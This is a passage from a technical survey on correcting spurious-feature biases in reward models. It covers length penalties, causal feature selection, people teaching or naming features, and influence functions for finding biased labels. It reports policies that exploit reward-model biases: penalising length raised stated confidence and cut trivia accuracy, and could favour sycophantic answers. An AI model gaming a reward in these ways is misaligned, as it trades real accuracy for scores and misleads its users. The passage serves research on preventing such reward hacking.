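| Less correct | +0.3 | 0 | Success |
| Less correct and less confident | +0.3 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| More correct and less confident | −0.3 | +0.3 | Substitution |
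| More correct | −0.3 | 0 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the old reward for length had encouraged the policy to write long, hedged answers. Without that reward, the hedges disappear and confidence rises, even though the reward for confidence stayed the same.

The audit examples, the reward model and the correction are the same in all four rows, so every score computed from them is also the same, including ranking accuracy, measures of reliance and any future benchmark. Even knowing the true reward of every audit example doesn't help, because the examples don't show how length and confidence are correlated in a particular starting model's answers.

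Tests based on rankings also can't detect changes in the scale of the scores, which corrections usually cause. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged, but it has the same effect on training as halving $\beta$, so the policy moves further from its starting point.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that measuring the true reward and every other spurious feature in both trained policies' answers is enough to separate the outcomes. This requires a list of spurious features and a way to measure the true reward.

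### Shorter, more confident and less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether substitution occurs in practice by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, by reinforcement learning with Skywork-V2-8B as the reward model. They subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words), with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

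| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Chance that a correct answer carries more stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

Multiple-choice accuracy and a measure of sycophancy did not change, to within the margin of error. An evaluation that tracked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have made the penalty look successful. The penalty caused the damage, since training without it left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels.

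The experiment shows clearly that accuracy fell, but less clearly why. Shorter answers may drop both caveats and useful reasoning, so the rise in confidence may not have caused the loss of accuracy. The researchers also chose the size of the penalty instead of estimating it from how much the reward model relied on length. Fein and colleagues had found that this reward model, among others, already penalised verbose answers to mathematics questions, so the bias the penalty was meant to correct may have been small or even reversed.

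Lamparth and colleagues therefore also tested two published corrections, using best-of-$N$ selection with five reward models. One adjusts scores so that length and reward are uncorrelated across a dataset. On general prompts, it cut the average size of that correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. But selection compares only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers. For three of them, the new correlation was stronger than the original. On mathematics questions, the same correction left all five models favouring longer answers, and one model's selections became 3.6 points less accurate.

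The other correction, which deletes the length direction, comes from *One Bias After Another*, a study that shares several authors with this one. This correction performed better, improving the quality of the selected answers to general prompts for four of the five reward models.

Features other than confidence can also correlate with length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a personal dispute. After controlling for the model and the prompt, answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A penalty on length could therefore favour flattery in such cases.

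They then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from their own retests. Twelve others reported that the trained policy had improved but did not track the other spurious features, so their results don't rule out contaminated success. The remaining 13 did not measure whether the policy's true reward changed. None reported enough to establish a clean success, and none measured confidence in the policy's answers, even though a length penalty is likely to affect it.

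### Checking selected features again

The same gap affects causal feature selection. A Markov boundary search or ICP run on recorded comparisons selects features based on how they relate in that data, and training a policy can change those relations. Suppose a search finds that confidence adds nothing to the prediction of correctness once length is known, because confident answers in the data are nearly always short. Developers could then stop monitoring confidence and miss a policy that learns to write long, confident answers.

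Features chosen on fixed data therefore need a second test on answers from a policy trained on the resulting reward. Lamparth and colleagues recommend running best-of-$N$ selection or a short run of reinforcement learning from at least two different starting models, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. Developers can then label the new answers and repeat the feature search on them to see whether it returns the same set. They need to repeat this after each further round of training, because the policy changes.

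## Asking people which features should count

Tests on a trained policy's answers can reveal which features a reward model rewards, but not which ones it should reward. According to *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), researchers judge a feature relevant or irrelevant by how they interpret the task, not by anything in the data. Designers could therefore ask people which features should count. De Haan and colleagues asked an expert what to do in particular situations, but people can also demonstrate a feature, name it, give it as a reason for a preference, or choose between models that use different features.

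### Teaching a robot a missing feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way for people to teach a robot a feature that its reward function lacks. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop, and its reward depends only on the cup's angle and its distance from the table. A person pushes the arm away from the laptop. If the robot estimates that its known features explain the push poorly, it asks for *feature traces*. The person starts each trace with the arm above the laptop, where the missing feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance seems comfortable.

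A neural network learns the feature from the order of the states, since the feature's value should decrease at each step. Traces in one experiment averaged 39 states, and a trace of that length gives 741 ordered pairs. A demonstration of the whole task provides less information about any one feature, because it reflects all of the person's goals and the trade-offs between them.

The researchers compared this method with deep inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the whole reward from demonstrations, on three tasks with a real robot arm. Each task had one missing feature. The taught features led to a more accurate reward at every amount of data tested, even though the other method received more data points.

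Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, giving ten traces for each. Their features were far more accurate than random ones and not significantly worse than the researchers' own ($p = 0.096$). However, a study this small could miss a moderate difference. Rewards built on these features were more accurate than those the rival method learned from expert demonstrations.

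The researchers told participants which features to teach, so the study doesn't show that people would notice which one was missing. Bobu and colleagues add that people may not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort. Correlations in the raw data also made it hard to learn from both positions and rotations, so the researchers themselves had to choose which of the two to train each feature on. In a follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), people can teach every feature separately before they teach the combined reward.

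### Naming features in words

Describing a feature can be quicker than demonstrating it. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 instructions such as "Bring me something to drink water out of". For each of 29 object types and 81 colours and textures, they asked it whether the target could have that property. Their method, LGA, blanks out everything irrelevant in the image and trains a policy to imitate 10 to 50 demonstrations.

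LGA was tested on 13 simulated tasks, and 18 participants wrote feature lists by hand or corrected GPT-4's. Policies trained with any of these lists succeeded more often than policies trained by ordinary imitation, at every number of demonstrations. In further tests, LGA's policies also performed better when colours changed or a distractor appeared. Correcting GPT-4's list took participants significantly less time than writing one by hand ($p < 0.001$).

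The lists contained errors even for such simple tasks. GPT-4's list for a vowel with several colours on it included plain yellow. The researchers' reference list for a consonant in a warm colour left out the letter T, which GPT-4 included.

In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) used language to select inputs for a reward model. Their robot arm delivers a mug near a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the scene. Each simulated user likes, dislikes or ignores each of five features, such as closeness to the laptop. Excluding the user who ignores all five leaves $3^5-1=242$ possible preferences.

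GPT-4o reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant or irrelevant. Training then adds noise to the irrelevant numbers one at a time and penalises any change in the reward:

$$\lambda \sum_{j\ \text{irrelevant}} \big|\,r(s^{(j)}) - r(s)\,\big|,$$

where $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with noise added to number $j$. If GPT-4o wrongly marks an input as irrelevant, the reward model can still learn from the demonstrations to use it. Deleting the inputs outright gives no such second chance, and it worked poorly with GPT-4o's masks. A reward model that received the instructions without any masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match the softer method.

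The next table shows the precision and recall of GPT-4o's choices of relevant inputs.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Ambiguous, such as "Stay away" | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by GPT-5 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

GPT-5 clarified an instruction by comparing the user's demonstration with the shortest path. For example, if the arm detoured around the laptop, "Stay away" probably referred to the laptop. GPT-5's suggestions included the right instruction 76% of the time. Clarification removed many unnecessary inputs but didn't recover missing ones, which had done more damage in the earlier tests on simulated tables.

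A real-robot experiment learned a reward from 1,200 demonstrations by two experts, then used it to pick a trajectory from a fixed set. GPT-4o's masks reduced the average shortfall from the best trajectory by 45%, and perfect masks reduced it by 59%.

People can also name a feature while they compare two examples. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* describes a user who prefers a mushroom because of its colour and shape, which may imply that its weight doesn't matter. ReCouPLe, a method by Minjune Hwang and colleagues, learns from stated reasons like this. It splits the description of each robot run into a part aligned with the reason and a remainder. Training makes the aligned part explain the preference and, in one version, makes the remainder contribute equally to both runs' scores.

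In one test, a robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in training. When the researchers swapped the colours, an ordinary reward model ranked only 54% of pairs correctly. Adding data from a second task in which the larger cube was blue raised this to 60%, and adding the reason "the cube is larger" raised it to 82%. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, accuracy was still 78%. But the researchers generated these reasons automatically and they were always correct, whereas people may give a reason that had little to do with their choice.

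### Choosing between explanations

Someone who can't describe the right feature may still recognise a model that uses it. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train one network with several outputs. They train each output to fit the labelled data, while making the outputs' predictions on unlabelled data from a new setting as independent of each other as possible. If every cow in the labelled photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, one output may learn to recognise the animal and another the background. A person then labels a few photographs on which the outputs disagree, such as one of a cow in the desert, and the developers keep the output that is right most often.

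Lee and colleagues use independence instead of maximum disagreement because two outputs that always disagree could both depend on the background, with one reversing the other's answers.

They tested the method on bird photographs in which every waterbird in training appeared over water and every landbird over land. The method's accuracy in the worst-performing group was 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two models. With four labels from the new setting, it did better than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. It was less successful on a standard dataset of faces, where its accuracy in the worst group was 55%, compared with 81% for the best rival, when the researchers tuned each method using group labels.

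Sometimes a person can choose between a model's outputs without any new labels. In another test, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, and in training the two always indicated the same label. A heat map of a single image showed that one output used the digit and the other used the vehicle. Anyone who knew that the label referred to the vehicle could choose the correct output.

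To use this method for reward models, developers would need unlabelled answers in which the competing features don't occur together, such as short correct answers and long wrong ones. The person choosing also needs to apply the right standard, since a reviewer who likes long answers would pick the output that rewards length.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes a related approach in which a person sees an image beside an altered version and decides whether to add the altered one to the training data. A control experiment replaces the person's decisions with random ones, to check that any improvement comes from the person's judgement and not just from having more images.

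### Finding biased labels with trusted examples

Developers can also use a small set of trusted comparisons to find biased labels in a large dataset. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate how giving one training comparison $d$ slightly more weight would change the reward model's loss on the trusted set:

$$\mathcal{I}(d) = -\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(d).$$

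Here $\ell(d)$ is the loss on that comparison, the gradients are with respect to the reward model's weights, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive value means the comparison makes the model worse at predicting the trusted labels. Calculating $H^{-1}$ exactly is impractical for a language model, so the method uses an approximation.

The experiments used 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. In one, 6.56% of the labels (about 980) were flipped to favour longer answers, and in another, 4.17% (about 630) were flipped to favour sycophantic ones. A randomly chosen flipped label had a higher influence score than an unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. For the other scoring methods, the figure was about 60%.

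They then looked for length bias in the original labels. Reviewers judged 47 of the 100 highest-scoring labels wrong, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. The other 53 high-scoring labels were correct or ties, so developers should review such labels instead of reversing them automatically.

The trusted set determines what the method treats as a bias. For length, Min and colleagues used 2,629 comparisons in which the chosen answer was both helpful and short. Trusted sets as small as 50 comparisons also worked, but performance fell to 62% when the trusted set came from a different dataset.

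### One procedure for the assistant

Developers can combine these methods with causal selection. In the earlier example, the assistant's raters approve 90% of correct answers, 60% of long wrong answers and 30% of short wrong ones.

The developers begin by listing candidate features. A language model can suggest some, as in Crome. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses preference data into written principles, which could supply more features. Suppose the list contains correctness, length, topic and whether the answer admits uncertainty, but not flattery. The developers then won't ask about flattery in any later step, and the search may attribute its effect to a feature that tends to accompany it. The measurements could also be wrong, for instance if graders make mistakes when recording correctness.

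Next, the developers search for the features that the labels depend on. In the invented data, both Grow-Shrink and ICP return correctness and length. The search can fail if two features always occur together, if something unrecorded affects both the answers and the labels, or if raters judge differently in different environments.

The developers can also check whether the trained reward model uses a feature. *UNMASK* (2026) tests text classifiers on examples where a cue is present but the correct label contradicts it. A classifier that relies on the cue will wrongly predict the label the cue suggests more often than it does when the cue is absent. For length, the developers would look at pairs in which the shorter answer is correct.

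They then compare the selected features with a written list of intended ones. For example, the designers might want answers to be correct and to admit uncertainty, but the raters might ignore admissions of uncertainty.

| Feature | Labels depend on it | On the written list | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Yes | Yes | Keep it |
| Length | Yes | No | Ask reviewers whether it should count |
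| Admitting uncertainty | No | Yes | Collect labels that reward it |
| Topic | No | No | Leave it out |

Selection lets the developers ask fewer questions, because they can concentrate on the features where the labels and the list don't match. But the designers may have left something off the list, such as the useful detail in some long answers, so a mismatch is a reason to ask about the feature rather than delete it.

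To ask reviewers whether length should count, the developers take 200 short answers that a program has shown to be wrong and pad a random half without adding content. The original raters would approve about 60 of the padded answers and 30 of the others, a gap of more than four standard errors. Careful reviewers should reject nearly all 200. Reviewers who share the raters' bias would reproduce the gap, but the developers would notice because every approval is a mistake. No program can provide such a check for tone or style, so the developers could mistake a shared bias for a legitimate preference.

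The developers then retrain the reward model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the original approval rates imply that padding a short wrong answer raises its score by 1.25 points. To remove this incentive, the developers can add pairs of padded and unpadded answers with the same content, labeled as ties. They can also use influence scores to find old labels that need review. This step assumes that the padded versions differ only in length and that the reward model generalizes from these pairs to other answers. If some of the added text was useful, the model may also learn to ignore useful detail.

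Finally, they train a policy, test its answers and repeat the search on new labels for those answers. These tests can miss a feature that nobody listed, so reviewers should also read some of the highest-scoring answers without a checklist and add anything suspicious to the next round's candidates.

### When nobody can complete the list

For open-ended tasks, designers may not be able to write down everything they want. Even experts struggle to define what makes a story good or personal advice sensible. Bobu and colleagues say that, for real-world tasks, it is impossible to list in advance every feature users might care about. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also think it implausible to list every causal factor, and warn that leaving out any factor that affects the reward biases the estimated effects of the others.

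One reply is that raters may respond to few features. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports that between five and ten concepts account for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets. Developers could discuss each of these with reviewers. However, a feature found in one answer in a thousand explains very little of the existing labels, and a policy could still learn to put it in every answer. Searching for rarer features produces far more candidates. Zhang and colleagues had too many to interpret by hand and used GPT-4o to describe them, so reviewers would also have to trust its descriptions.

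Designers can also start with an incomplete list of features and extend it when those features can't explain the feedback, as Bobu and colleagues' robot does after an unexplained push. This works when somebody objects to the behaviour. Raters who like padding won't object to it, and a reward model that already includes length will fit their choices well.

Ruling out particular features is often easier than listing everything that should count. Designers can decide that padding shouldn't raise a story's score without defining a good story, and reviewers can judge pairs of examples without stating a general rule. An incomplete list of exclusions is still useful, but it protects only against the features on it. Removing the reward for one feature can also lead a policy to rely more on another.
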